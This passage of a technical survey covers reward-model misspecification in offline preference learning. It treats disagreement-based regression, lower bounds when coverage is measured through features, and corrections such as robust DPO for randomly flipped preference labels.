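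Zhang and colleagues also show that the corruption level need not be known when the data cover every direction well, since their algorithm then works without pessimism. They attribute the difficulty offline to the learner's inability to test its current policy on new data. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also assumes a known amount of corruption for its guarantee under coverage of a single policy. These results don't carry over directly to misspecification, because an adversary can make a wrong reward fit the data perfectly, whereas uncorrupted labels may reveal that the class is wrong, as they do in the one-function example.

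But uncorrupted labels don't always reveal this error. Suppose r̄ rates two equally common responses as equal on every prompt, but one actually wins 60% of the time, and which one varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. If each prompt appears only once, the labels look like fair coin tosses, just as they would if r̄ were right. The average error is about 0.2, but no analysis of these labels can distinguish it from zero.

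The learner can solve this estimation problem by collecting two independent labels for the same pair. It subtracts the win probability that r̄ predicts from each label, then multiplies the two differences. The average of this product is the mean squared error in r̄'s win probabilities, because the noise in the two labels is independent and cancels on average. In this example the average is 0.01, and about 2,500 doubly labeled pairs of different responses would put the estimate two standard errors above zero. The learner can divide the estimate by γ² to get an upper estimate of the squared error in reward gaps, then use that to set W or β. The estimate is still an average over the reference policy's responses, so it can easily miss a large error on a response as rare as the one in the one-function example.

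## An algorithm that avoids amplification when the error is small everywhere

Suppose some function r̄ in the reward class is within ε∞ of the true reward on every response. Then r̄ is off by at most ε∞ under any policy, but the bound for the pessimistic policy still multiplies the approximation error by a coverage factor. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that least squares can incur this amplified error and that a different algorithm avoids the amplification.

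In this setting, the labels are noisy numbers that average to the true reward, such as 1 or 0 for a program that passes or fails a test. The learner sees labeled responses from π_ref and must then predict rewards for responses from another policy π, which it knows nothing about in advance. The only assumption about π is that its density ratio to π_ref is at most C∞.

### How least squares amplifies the error

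With unlimited data, least squares finds the function in the class with the smallest mean squared error under π_ref. That error is at most ε∞², because r̄ is in the class. The mean squared error under π is at most C∞ times the error under π_ref, so it is at most C∞ε∞². Proposition 2.2 of the paper shows that the error under π can come arbitrarily close to this bound.

The construction uses only two functions. Every response has true reward ½, and the labels are fair coin tosses. A set of responses, A, has total reference probability 1/C∞, and π produces only responses from A. The first function, r̄, is too high by ε∞ everywhere. The second, r_bad, is correct outside A but too high inside it by slightly less than √C∞·ε∞.

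Under π_ref, the mean squared error of r_bad is slightly less than (1/C∞) × C∞ε∞² = ε∞², so least squares selects it over r̄. Under π, its mean squared error is almost C∞ε∞². For ε∞ = 0.01 and C∞ = 1,000, r_bad is too high by almost 0.32 on one in a thousand responses drawn from π_ref. Its mean squared error under π is almost 0.1, compared with 0.0001 for r̄.

The error causes no regret in this example because all responses are equally good, but it would after a small change. If we lower the true reward, r_bad and r̄ by 0.3 in A, r_bad still ranks A above everything else. A policy that maximizes r_bad then has regret 0.3, while r̄ ranks the responses correctly.

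Amortila and colleagues show that some obvious alternatives to least squares don't prevent misspecification amplification. Audibert's star algorithm, which can return a mixture of two functions, chooses an equal mixture of r̄ and r_bad, whose squared error under π is still about 0.027. Minimizing the largest error instead of the average fails because it can select a wrong prediction over the correct one. If a response passes its test a quarter of the time, the correct prediction of ¼ has a largest error of ¾, while a prediction of ½ has a largest error of only ½. Reweighting the data toward π would work, but it requires knowing π.

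According to Lee and colleagues, Maran and Szepesvári (2025) showed that for linear classes, least squares can multiply the largest error by the Lebesgue constant, which is the most that projecting onto the class can magnify a function's maximum. This constant depends on the features and the training distribution.

### Comparing functions only where they disagree

In the example, r_bad wins because it is slightly more accurate on the 99.9% of responses outside A. Disagreement-based regression, the paper's algorithm, ignores such small advantages. For a threshold τ, it chooses the function r in the class that minimizes

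max over g in the class of (1/n) Σ W(y_i) × [(r(y_i) − u_i)² − (g(y_i) − u_i)²],

where u_i is the label of response y_i, and W(y) is 1 if |r(y) − g(y)| ≥ τ and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm therefore compares each candidate r with every rival g. The filter W drops the responses on which the two roughly agree. On the rest, the algorithm subtracts the rival's squared error from the candidate's, so a positive score means that the rival fits better. It judges each candidate by its largest score over all rivals. It subtracts because the filter keeps a different set of responses for each pair, and some sets have noisier labels than others, so raw errors would not be comparable across pairs.

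In the example, r̄ and r_bad differ by only 0.01 outside A, which is below the threshold τ = 3ε∞ = 0.03, so the filter drops all those responses. Inside A they differ by about 0.31 and r̄ is clearly better, so the algorithm selects it. About 38 labels from A would put the difference in squared error two standard errors above zero, which means about 38,000 labels in all.

The proof for a class of K functions takes three steps, with τ = 3ε∞:

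1. Wherever r and r̄ differ by at least 3ε∞, r is off by at least 2ε∞ and r̄ by at most ε∞. So r̄ has the smaller expected squared error on every response that the filter keeps. With unlimited data, no rival has a positive score against r̄.
2. With finite data, chance can give a rival a positive score, but only a small one. Because r's error is at least twice r̄'s on the kept responses, the variance of each label's contribution is at most 12 times its mean. Bernstein's inequality then gives a sampling error of order (log K)/n instead of √((log K)/n).
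3. The chosen function r̂ has the lowest worst score, so its worst score is no higher than r̄'s, which is at most of order (log K)/n. Since r̄ is one of the rivals, r̂'s score against r̄ is also that small.

It remains to move from π_ref to π. Responses on which r̂ is off by less than 4ε∞ contribute at most 16ε∞² to its squared error under any policy. On the others, r̂ differs from r̄ by at least 3ε∞, so the filter keeps them, and step 3 limits how far r̂'s squared error there exceeds ε∞². Only this excess grows by a factor of C∞. With probability at least 1 − δ,

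squared error under π ≤ 17ε∞² + (160/3) · C∞ · log(2K/δ)/n.

Coverage now multiplies only the term that vanishes with more data. Least squares controls the total error under π_ref but not how that error is distributed across responses. Disagreement-based regression controls both, because the share of reference responses on which r̂ is off by 4ε∞ or more goes to zero as n grows.

### What the guarantee is worth

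For ε∞ = 0.01 and C∞ = 1,000, the lasting term is 0.0017, but it can be as large as 0.1 with least squares. In units of reward, the root-mean-square error is 0.04 instead of 0.32.

The constant 17 makes the guarantee no better than that of least squares when C∞ is 17 or less. The algorithm's actual error can come close to this bound. In the two-function example with C∞ = 16, r_bad and r̄ differ by slightly less than 3ε∞ inside A, so the filter drops every response. The two functions then tie, and the algorithm may return r_bad, which has a squared error of almost 16ε∞². Setting τ = 2ε∞ lowers the constant from 17 to 10, but the sampling term in the proof then shrinks only as 1/√n. Amortila and colleagues don't know the best possible constant, or whether a smaller one requires slower convergence.

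The sampling term can be large. With 1,000 functions, δ = 0.05 and C∞ = 1,000, bringing the whole bound below 0.1 takes almost 6 million labels, and bringing the sampling term down to 0.0017 takes about 330 million. The bound's constants are probably loose, since 38,000 labels were roughly enough in the example.

Unlike the pessimistic methods of the previous section, this algorithm doesn't need to know the approximation error. The learner can try τ = 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and keep the functions with nearly the lowest worst score at each threshold. It then finds the smallest threshold for which some function belongs to that set and to the sets for all larger thresholds, and returns such a function. Since r̄ belongs to the set at every threshold above 3ε∞, the search never stops at too large a threshold. Because each threshold is half the one before, the constant can rise from 17 to about 50.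 The final threshold may be well below 3ε∞, so it can't be used to estimate how wrong the class is.

### Offline reinforcement learning and coverage

Amortila and colleagues also apply the filter to problems with many steps, where each function f estimates the long-run reward of an action. The Bellman backup of f is the immediate reward plus the discounted value that f gives the best next action. They assume that some function in the class is within ε∞ of its own backup at every point, and that the backup of every function in the class is within ε∞ of some function in the class. They add the filter to an existing min-max algorithm and leave the rest unchanged. With H = 1/(1 − discount factor), Theorem 4.1 gives

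regret ≤ constant × H × [ε∞ + √(C∞ · log(K/δ)/n)].

The regret bound for the standard version of the algorithm has ε∞√C∞ in place of ε∞. The proof gives a lasting term of 8Hε∞, with 4Hε∞ each for the comparator and the learned policy. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε∞ = 0.01, this term is 0.8, out of a maximum total reward of 10. A discount factor of zero gives the single-response problem, where the lasting term is 8ε∞.

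In this theorem, C∞ must bound the density ratio of every policy the class could produce. This is a demanding condition for language models, since a policy that always gives one response with reference probability 10^(−12) has a density ratio of 10^12, and the bound is then useless unless n is larger than 10^12. Lower bounds rule out a similar result if coverage is measured only through features. Best-of-N and chi-squared penalties both cap the density ratio. With either method and enough data, the reward error under the learned policy is at most about 4ε∞, however large N or small β is.

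For single responses, pessimism could remove the condition altogether. The following argument is a sketch, not a published theorem. For online learning, Amortila and colleagues use the filter to build a confidence set of all functions with a low worst score. Suppose an offline learner builds the same set and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. With high probability, r̄ is in the set, so the learned policy's true reward is at least its worst-case reward minus ε∞. Every function in the set is close to r̄ on most reference responses, so the comparator's worst-case reward is at least its true reward minus 4ε∞ and a sampling error. The regret is then at most

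5ε∞ + a constant × √(C^π · log(K/δ)/n),

where π is the comparator. The learned policy's coverage no longer matters, and the comparator's coverage multiplies only the sampling error.

### Computation and pointwise accuracy

For a class of 1,000 functions, a computer can compare all 499,500 pairs. For a neural network, it would have to solve a min-max problem whose objective is neither smooth nor convex, because the filter switches abruptly between 0 and 1. Amortila and colleagues say the method doesn't appear to be computationally tractable, and leave a more efficient procedure to future work. They ran no experiments and leave open how common amplification is in practice.

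Work on a related problem gives some reason to expect computational difficulty. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learning a distribution over sequences when no model in the class matches it exactly. Standard next-token training can multiply the approximation error by a factor that grows with sequence length. A min-max estimator keeps the factor constant but is impractical to compute. For a simple class of linear models, the paper proves under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor. The amplification in that problem comes from sequence length rather than coverage, so the result doesn't show that disagreement-based regression is hard. It does show that the data can contain enough information to avoid amplification even when no efficient algorithm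 can extract it.

The other serious limitation is the assumption of pointwise accuracy. Average accuracy isn't enough, as the earlier one-function class and the lower bound for a fixed reward model showed. If a reward model is accurate on ordinary answers but badly wrong about a rare kind of answer, ε∞ is large and the theorem's guarantee is weak.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) proposes another option for learners that can choose their training inputs, which is to select inputs on which the sampling error is likely to offset the misspecification error. Offline learners cannot do this because their dataset is fixed.

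### A sketch for preference labels

There seems to be no published version of disagreement-based regression for preferences. The closest work is by Lee and colleagues, who cite the method but analyze ordinary squared loss on numerical rewards. The following is therefore a sketch of how the method could extend to preferences.

We can treat each comparison as an input (y, y′) with label 1 if y wins and 0 otherwise. A reward function r predicts that y wins with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)). If r̄ is within ε∞ of the true reward everywhere, up to a shift per prompt, its reward gaps are within 2ε∞ of the true gaps. The slope of σ is at most ¼, so the win probabilities under r̄ are within ε∞/2 of the true ones. The theorem then applies to win probabilities, with ε∞/2 in place of ε∞. The theorem requires squared loss instead of the usual log-likelihood, because Amortila and colleagues leave other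 losses open.

With enough data, the fitted win probabilities are within 2ε∞ of the truth on almost all pairs. To bound regret, we compare the learned policy and the comparator separately with π_ref. Each pair then has one response from π_ref, which keeps the density ratio at C∞. Pairing the two policies with each other could raise it to C∞². Inverting σ multiplies the error by at most 1/γ, where γ is the smallest slope of σ. Each policy therefore contributes at most 2ε∞/γ, and the lasting regret is at most 4ε∞/γ.

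A different filter removes γ from this term. We keep a pair only when the two candidates' reward gaps on it differ by at least τ, but still score the candidates by squared error in win probability. The slope of σ changes by at most a factor of e^a over a distance a, so it is nearly constant over short distances. For ε∞ = 0.01, setting τ to about 6.1ε∞ ensures that r's error in win probability is at least twice r̄'s on every kept pair, as the proof requires. On the dropped pairs, the fitted reward gap is within about 8.1ε∞ of the true gap. The lasting regret is then about 16ε∞ for any range of rewards, and 1/γ multiplies only the sampling error.

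The table shows the resulting regret bounds with unlimited data, for ε∞ = 0.01 and C∞ = 1,000. A bound is informative only if it is below the largest possible reward gap.

| Largest reward gap | Least squares on win probabilities | Filter on win probabilities | Filter on reward gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 48 | 6.0 | 0.16 |

In the earlier example with a rare, worthless response, maximum likelihood gave the feature φ a weight w of about 0.24 instead of the more accurate −0.5 because 0.24 fit the comparisons between the two common responses slightly better. The greedy policy then had regret 0.5. If w lies between −1 and 1, the filter on win probabilities drops every comparison between the common responses, since no two candidates differ by enough there. Only comparisons with the rare response remain, and a w near −0.5 fits them best. With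 unlimited data, every function the algorithm can return has a negative w, so the greedy policy gives the first common response and has regret 0.05. Distinguishing w = −0.5 from w = 0.24 would take roughly 130 comparisons with the rare response, or about 65,000 comparisons in all.

The same filter could work with DPO's implicit rewards, but they make pointwise accuracy harder to achieve. With ε∞ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, some policy in the class would have to give every response a probability within a factor of about 1.2 of the optimal regularized policy's. For a 500-token response, that allows an average log-probability error of only 0.0004 per token.

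## Lower bounds when coverage is measured through features

Disagreement-based regression keeps the lasting error close to ε∞, but it requires a bounded density ratio. Theorems for linear rewards often require only a small relative condition number κ, which is possible even for a response that never appears in the data. A small κ is enough when the true reward is exactly linear. If a linear function is only within ε∞ of the true reward, results from 2019 show that amplification of this error can be unavoidable.

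### One good response among a million

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies a learner that can query any response and see its true reward without noise. Each of the k responses has d known features, and some linear function of these features is within ε∞ of the true reward for every response. The learner has to find a nearly optimal response. Offline learning is harder because the learner can't choose which responses to examine, so lower bounds for this problem also apply to offline methods.

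The construction uses the fact that far more than d vectors in d dimensions can be nearly perpendicular to each other. Suppose each response has 10,000 features, each set to +0.01 or −0.01 by a coin toss. Every feature vector then has length 1, and the inner product of two of them typically has size about 0.01. A million responses form about 500 billion pairs, but the largest inner product among them is almost certainly below 0.105. In general, we can choose k unit vectors in d dimensions whose pairwise inner products are all at most about √(8 log k/d).

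One good response can hide among these vectors:

1. Pick one response at random and give it a true reward of 0.095. All the others have reward 0.
2. Set the weights θ to 0.095 times the good response's feature vector. The linear function then gives the good response exactly 0.095, because its vector has length 1.
3. For any other response, the linear function gives 0.095 times an inner product below 0.105, which is at most 0.01 in size. So ε∞ = 0.01.

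The same features work no matter which response is good, so they don't help the learner find it. A query that returns 0 rules out only one response. Lattimore and colleagues prove that a learner that must always find the good response needs (k + 1)/2 queries on average, or about 500,000 here. A learner that stops after 100,000 queries and guesses is right at most about 10% of the time, so its expected regret is at least 0.086.

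A dataset of 100,000 preference comparisons includes at most 200,000 different responses, so the expected regret is at least 0.076. Even a comparison that includes the good response provides little information, because that response wins only 52.4% of the time.

Only a limit on queries makes the problem hard, since querying every response would reveal the good one. The exact condition is that for any target regret g above ε∞, there are features for which guaranteeing regret below g takes at least

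½ exp((d − 1)ε∞²/(8g²))

queries on average for some true reward. The next table gives this number for d = 10,000 and ε∞ = 0.01.

| Target regret | Minimum average number of queries |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 10^135 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 × 10^21 |
| 0.1 | 134,000 |
| 0.2 | 11 |

The threshold is of order ε∞√d, which equals 1 here, although the constant makes the bound weak even when ε∞√d is well below 1. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) gives a version for learners that choose repeatedly and see noisy rewards. If the best action beats the others by Δ, and ε∞ is at least of order Δ/√d, up to logarithms, the learner can lose about Δ in every round. This holds while the number of rounds is below a constant times the number of actions. With more rounds, a standard algorithm that ignores the features is close to optimal.

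The construction comes from Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, who used it for problems with many steps. Their learner walks down a binary tree with H levels, and only one of the final states has a reward. Linear functions of the features approximate the long-run reward of every policy to within ε∞. Finding a policy within ½ of the best with probability 0.9 takes a number of attempts of order

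min{number of states, 2^H, exp(dε∞²/16)}.

With 40 levels, ε∞ = 0.1 and about 44,000 features, this is on the order of a trillion. The bound holds even if the learner is given the whole tree, just as the text that results from adding a token is known in language generation. The difficulty comes entirely from the unknown reward. Du and colleagues also point out that random features are enough, so almost every choice of features is a hard case in this problem.

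### When features do help

Lattimore and colleagues also show that a learner can achieve regret of at most 2ε∞(1 + √(2d)) with a number of queries that doesn't depend on k. The learner queries at most 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen responses, fits a linear function by least squares, and picks the response with the highest prediction.

The √d in this bound is the square root of a coverage measure. The fitted function's error on a response is at most ε∞ plus ε∞ times the square root of the response's leverage, which measures how far its features extend relative to those of the queried responses. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that d is the smallest maximum leverage that any choice of queries can achieve. Lattimore and colleagues use a slightly worse design, with leverage up to 2d, because it needs fewer distinct queries.

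The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant and a factor of √(log k), but the difference can be large in practice. For d = 10,000 and ε∞ = 0.01, the upper bound guarantees regret of at most 2.85 after about 89,000 queries, which is 30 times the 0.095 in the example with a million responses. This guarantee is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because regret then can't exceed 1. With ε∞ = 0.001, the bound would be 0.28.

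Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reconcile these lower bounds with earlier results suggesting that accurate features make learning easy. Let ε∞ be the feature error, d the number of features and k the number of responses. If the good response has reward 1 and the others 0, the hard construction requires ε∞√d to be at least √(8 log k). Their upper bound guarantees regret of at most ¼ after a moderate number of queries if ε∞√d is at most 1/100. With 10,000 features and a million responses, random features already achieve an error of 0.105, so an error that large is no evidence that the features are informative. An error below 0.0001 allows an efficient search. Neither condition covers errors between these two values.

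Amplification by √d also requires a change of distribution. Lattimore and colleagues note that when the test responses come from the same distribution as the training data, least squares has a mean squared error of order d/n + ε∞², with no factor of d on the approximation error. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) shows that even under a change of distribution, the amplification in the offline setting grows only logarithmically or polylogarithmically for certain kernel methods, which act like linear models with infinitely many features.

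### A fixed dataset needs only one feature

When the dataset is fixed, amplification can be unavoidable even with a single feature. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses have feature value +1, the other half have −1, and all of them have true reward 0. A response A, which never appears in the data, has feature value 10 and a true reward of either 0.1 or −0.1.

In the first case, the linear function 0.01φ is exactly right about A and off by 0.01 on every other response. The same is true of −0.01φ in the second case, so ε∞ is at most 0.01 in both. Every comparison in the dataset is a fair coin toss in both cases, so even unlimited data can't distinguish them. If the learned policy gives A with probability p, its regret is 0.1(1 − p) against A in the first case and 0.1p against π_ref in the second. For any p, at least one of these is 0.05 or more.

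For the policy that always gives A, κ = 50.5, because the squared feature difference averages 101 between A and a reference response and 2 between two reference responses. If A's feature value is larger, the same argument gives a minimum regret of ½ε∞√(2κ − 1) for any algorithm and any amount of data.

The density ratio is infinite in this example. If A instead appeared once in a million responses, C∞ would be a million and κ would hardly change, but the learner could find out whether A is good. As in the earlier two-response example, it would need about 1,600 comparisons between A and ordinary responses. The dataset would need about 800 million comparisons in total to include that many, and the regret would then disappear.

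The example with a million responses has the same structure. If π_ref samples all responses equally often, κ is about 5,000 for the good response, while C∞ is a million. κ measures how well the data determine a linear function, but not whether they include the response where the fitted function is most wrong.

### Transfer coefficients and density ratios

Amortila and colleagues describe this difference with a *transfer coefficient*. For single responses, it is the largest factor by which the mean squared gap between any function r in the class and r̄ can grow when responses come from another policy instead of π_ref. Here r̄ is the function within ε∞ of the true reward. For linear rewards, the coefficient depends only on the features. In the one-feature example, it is 100 for the policy that always gives A, because A's squared feature value is 100 and every other response's is 1.

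The transfer coefficient is never larger than the density-ratio bound, so assuming it is finite is a weaker requirement. Amortila and colleagues state that the 2019 constructions extend to offline learning under this requirement, where a lasting error of order ε∞ times the square root of the transfer coefficient is unavoidable. If the density ratio is bounded, their algorithm reduces the lasting error to a constant times ε∞. The density ratio limits how much any error can grow, including the gap between r̄ and the true reward, while the transfer coefficient only covers gaps between functions in the class.

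Offline RLHF theorems use both kinds of assumption. Zhu and colleagues measure coverage through features. Zhan and colleagues use a ratio of reward errors, which *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) states for prompts and responses. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a bounded density ratio for whole sequences of actions, but its analysis also works with a ratio of reward errors. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) assumes bounded density ratios for DPO and for RLHF that samples from the policy during training.

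| Theorem | Quantity with a bound | Policies it must hold for |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Feature coverage | Comparator |
| Zhan and colleagues | Ratio of reward errors | Comparator |
| *Adversarial Policy Optimization* | Density ratio | Optimal policy |
| Song and colleagues, DPO | Density ratio | All policies |
| Song and colleagues, RLHF | Density ratio | Policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref |

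The first two theorems therefore use assumptions of the transfer type, under which amplification can be unavoidable when the reward class is misspecified. Zhan and colleagues' ratio does include the true reward, so it is infinite in the one-feature example, where the function that gives every response 0 fits the data perfectly but is wrong about A. The regret bound is then useless. If the reward class is realizable, this can happen only if two functions in the class disagree.

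The other theorems do not rule out an algorithm that avoids amplification, although it can still occur with maximum likelihood. Song and colleagues also note that the density ratio can grow exponentially even if the KL divergence is small. For example, a policy that gives one response 10% of the time can have a density ratio of 22,000 on that response even when the KL divergence is below 1.

### Online learning with a KL penalty

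*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of pointwise error when the objective includes the KL penalty. The learner works online and sees a noisy numerical reward for each response, so the result doesn't directly cover offline preference data. The paper defines misspecification as ε∞, the smallest pointwise error of any function in the class.

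In each round, the algorithm fits a reward function by least squares and adds a bonus for responses whose rewards are still uncertain. The bonus includes ε∞, which the learner has to know. The algorithm then samples from the KL-regularized policy for this optimistic reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret over T rounds, with the KL penalty included, is at most a constant times

(1/β) × [D · log(NT/δ) + T · ε∞²],

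where N is the number of functions in the class and D measures its complexity. For linear rewards, D is at most of order d, up to logarithms.

The second term adds ε∞²/β to the regret of each round, which is 0.001 when ε∞ = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The error is squared because a small mistake in the reward causes only a second-order loss near the optimal regularized policy. As stated, this term doesn't grow with the complexity of the class.

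However, the proof appears to omit a factor. The algorithm measures its uncertainty about a response by the most that two functions can disagree there when their squared disagreements on past responses add up to at most λ, which must be at least of order Tε∞². The proof bounds the sum of squared uncertainties over all rounds by a constant times D. But suppose there are ten responses, the class allows each to have reward 0 or 1 independently, and λ = 100. Two functions can then differ by 1 on a response until the learner has tried it more than 100 times. Over 1,000 rounds the squared uncertainties can add up to 1,000, whereas D is about 7. The standard bound for this sum includes a factor of λ, which would change the extra regret per round to order Dε∞²/β, up to logarithms.

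The hidden-response construction also suggests that complexity must matter. With a million features and a trillion equally likely responses, one of which has a reward 0.5 higher than the rest, a linear function can be within 0.0074 of the rewards. When β = 0.009, the optimal regularized policy beats π_ref by 0.25. A learner loses nearly all of this in every round until it finds the good response, which takes hundreds of billions of rounds. The stated extra term is only 0.006 per round. This mismatch grows without limit as the numbers of features and responses increase together, so a larger constant can't remove it.

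Multiplying the term by D would remove the conflict. For linear rewards, the corrected term is about dε∞²/β, which equals ε∞√d when β = ε∞√d. Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work.

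## Random label flips: noise that can be removed if its rate is known

Even when the reward class contains the true reward, random label flips can cause the same kind of lasting error as a class that lacks it. Flips at rate η turn a win probability p into η + (1 − 2η)p. A learner that knows η can remove this error, but it needs more comparisons.

### How flips distort the fitted reward

At a flip rate of η = 0.2, a win probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, and 0.6 becomes 0.56. The better response still wins more often, but a Bradley-Terry learner infers reward gaps from the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. The gap for 0.9 falls from 2.20 to 1.05, or 48% of its true size, and the gap for 0.6 falls from 0.41 to 0.24, or 59%. No gap can appear larger than log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

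Because flips shrink reward gaps unevenly, the noisy win rates generally fit no reward function. In the toy case, the vague, plain and excellent answers have rewards 0, 1 and 2. After flips at η = 0.2, the win rates imply a gap of 0.57 between vague and plain, and the same gap between plain and excellent. A reward function with those two gaps would put vague and excellent 1.14 apart, but the win rate for that pair implies a gap of 0.99. The learner's model is therefore misspecified even if its class contains every possible reward function.

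With a linear reward class, a learner that doesn't correct for the flips can rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose the true reward is 6 for a correct answer plus 2 for each source cited, and nearly all compared pairs differ only in correctness or only by one source. With η = 0.2 and unlimited data, the uncorrected learner assigns about 1.38 to correctness and 0.99 to each source, which matches the noisy win rates almost perfectly. It then scores a wrong answer with two sources at 1.98 and a correct answer with none at 1.38, although their true rewards are 4 and 6. On a prompt that offers this choice, the greedy policy picks the wrong answer and has regret 2.

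Flips do less harm in more regular settings. If every response can have its own reward and both responses in a pair are drawn independently from π_ref, maximum likelihood matches each response's average win rate against π_ref. Flips preserve the order of these averages, so the fitted rewards are in the right order. In the toy case, both fitted gaps shrink from 1, to 0.56 and 0.51, which affects a KL-regularized policy much as nearly doubling β would. For linear rewards, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) note in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that random flips shrink the fitted weights without changing their direction if the feature differences are spread symmetrically in all directions.

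### Two corrections with opposite signs

Let m be the margin of a comparison, which in DPO is the implicit reward of the labeled winner minus that of the labeled loser. The usual loss is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). Robust DPO (rDPO), the method of *Provably Robust DPO*, replaces it with

[(1 − η)ℓ(m) − ηℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2η).

On average over the flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. Let m be the margin of the response that won before any flip. The label stays the same with probability 1 − η, and ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m) swap places with probability η. Averaging the two cases gives ℓ(m) a coefficient of [(1 − η)² − η²]/(1 − 2η) = 1 and ℓ(−m) a coefficient of [η(1 − η) − (1 − η)η]/(1 − 2η) = 0. This holds for any ℓ, so the same correction works for reward models and for other losses, such as the squared loss.

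An older heuristic, conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. Its loss is (1 − η)ℓ(m) + ηℓ(−m), with a plus sign where rDPO has a minus. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, we can rewrite both losses as the DPO loss plus a linear term:

rDPO: ℓ(m) − [η/(1 − 2η)] · m

cDPO: ℓ(m) + η · m

rDPO therefore favors larger margins than DPO, and cDPO favors smaller ones. The next table shows what each method converges to at η = 0.2 for a pair that many people have compared, if the policy can fit the pair freely.

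| True win probability | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.644 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.536 | 0.6 |

DPO reproduces the noisy win rate, and cDPO in effect applies the flips a second time. But cDPO protects against memorization. If each pair has only one label and the policy can fit every label, the margins grow without limit under DPO and rDPO, whereas cDPO's stop at log((1 − η)/η), or 1.39 here. rDPO's loss also has no lower bound, so memorizing a flipped label keeps lowering the loss. The theory excludes this by bounding the policy's parameters.

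A third option is to maximize the exact likelihood of the noisy labels, using the loss −log[η + (1 − 2η)σ(m)]. With the right η and a realizable class, the true reward minimizes the expected loss, though *Provably Robust DPO* counts it as a drawback that this loss is a biased estimate of the clean one. The exact loss also limits the influence of any single label. If η = 0.2 and the policy gives the labeled winner only a 1% chance of winning, the gradient weight of that comparison is 0.99 under DPO, 0.79 under cDPO and 1.32 under rDPO, but only 0.03 under the exact likelihood. However, the exact loss isn't convex, while rDPO's is convex for log-linear policies.

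### The cost in data

Zhou and colleagues describe the rDPO correction as shifting and scaling the labels. If a label z is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the method in effect replaces it with (z − η)/(1 − 2η). At η = 0.2, a win counts as 1.33 and a loss as −0.33. At η = 0.4, they count as 3 and −2. The corrected labels are right on average, but individual values vary more widely.

The correction multiplies the statistical error by 1/(1 − 2η), so reaching the same accuracy takes roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons. For a response that truly wins 73% of the time, the last column of the table gives the number of comparisons needed to put its noisy win rate two standard errors above one half.

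| Flip rate η | Error factor 1/(1 − 2η) | Data factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Comparisons to identify the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 113 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 | 464 |

The last column grows somewhat faster than the data factor because flips also make lopsided labels more variable.

A better algorithm probably can't avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2η), which Zhou and colleagues argue is tight for η between about 0.27 and one half. Flips reduce the KL divergence between the label distributions that two different rewards produce, so every algorithm needs more labels to tell the rewards apart. Their argument concerns flips added to protect privacy, but these have the same distribution as the random flips considered here. The factor multiplies only the error that vanishes with more data, so flips at a known rate cause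 no lasting regret.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

Suppose the learner assumes a rate η′ but the true rate is η. Repeating the averaging argument gives an expected loss of

ℓ(m) + [(η − η′)/(1 − 2η′)] · m,

where m is again the margin of the response that won before any flip. The second term is zero only if η′ = η, and more data doesn't reduce it. An η′ that is too small makes the fitted margins too small, and an η′ that is too large makes them too large. The table gives the fitted win probabilities when the true flip rate is 0.2.

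| Assumed rate η′ | True win probability 0.9 | True win probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.575 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | no finite fit | 0.65 |

With η′ = 0.3, matching the first pair would require a win probability of 1.1, which is impossible, so its margin grows until something else limits it. Overestimating the flip rate is therefore riskier than underestimating it by the same amount.

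Small errors in the assumed flip rate can matter too. In the example with correctness and sources, assuming a rate of 0.18 instead of 0.2 gives fitted values of 3.36 for correctness and 1.79 for each source. Two sources still outweigh correctness, and the regret is still 2. The factor 1/γ is large here because σ is nearly flat at a reward gap of 6, so a small error in the rate causes a large error in the fitted reward.

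With the extra term included, Zhou and colleagues' proof for linear rewards bounds the lasting root-mean-square error in the fitted reward differences by |η − η′|/(γ(1 − 2η′)). A pessimistic learner whose confidence set allows for this error has a lasting regret of at most a constant times √(dκ) times that bound. In the regret bound, coverage multiplies the error from a wrong flip rate, as it does other approximation errors.

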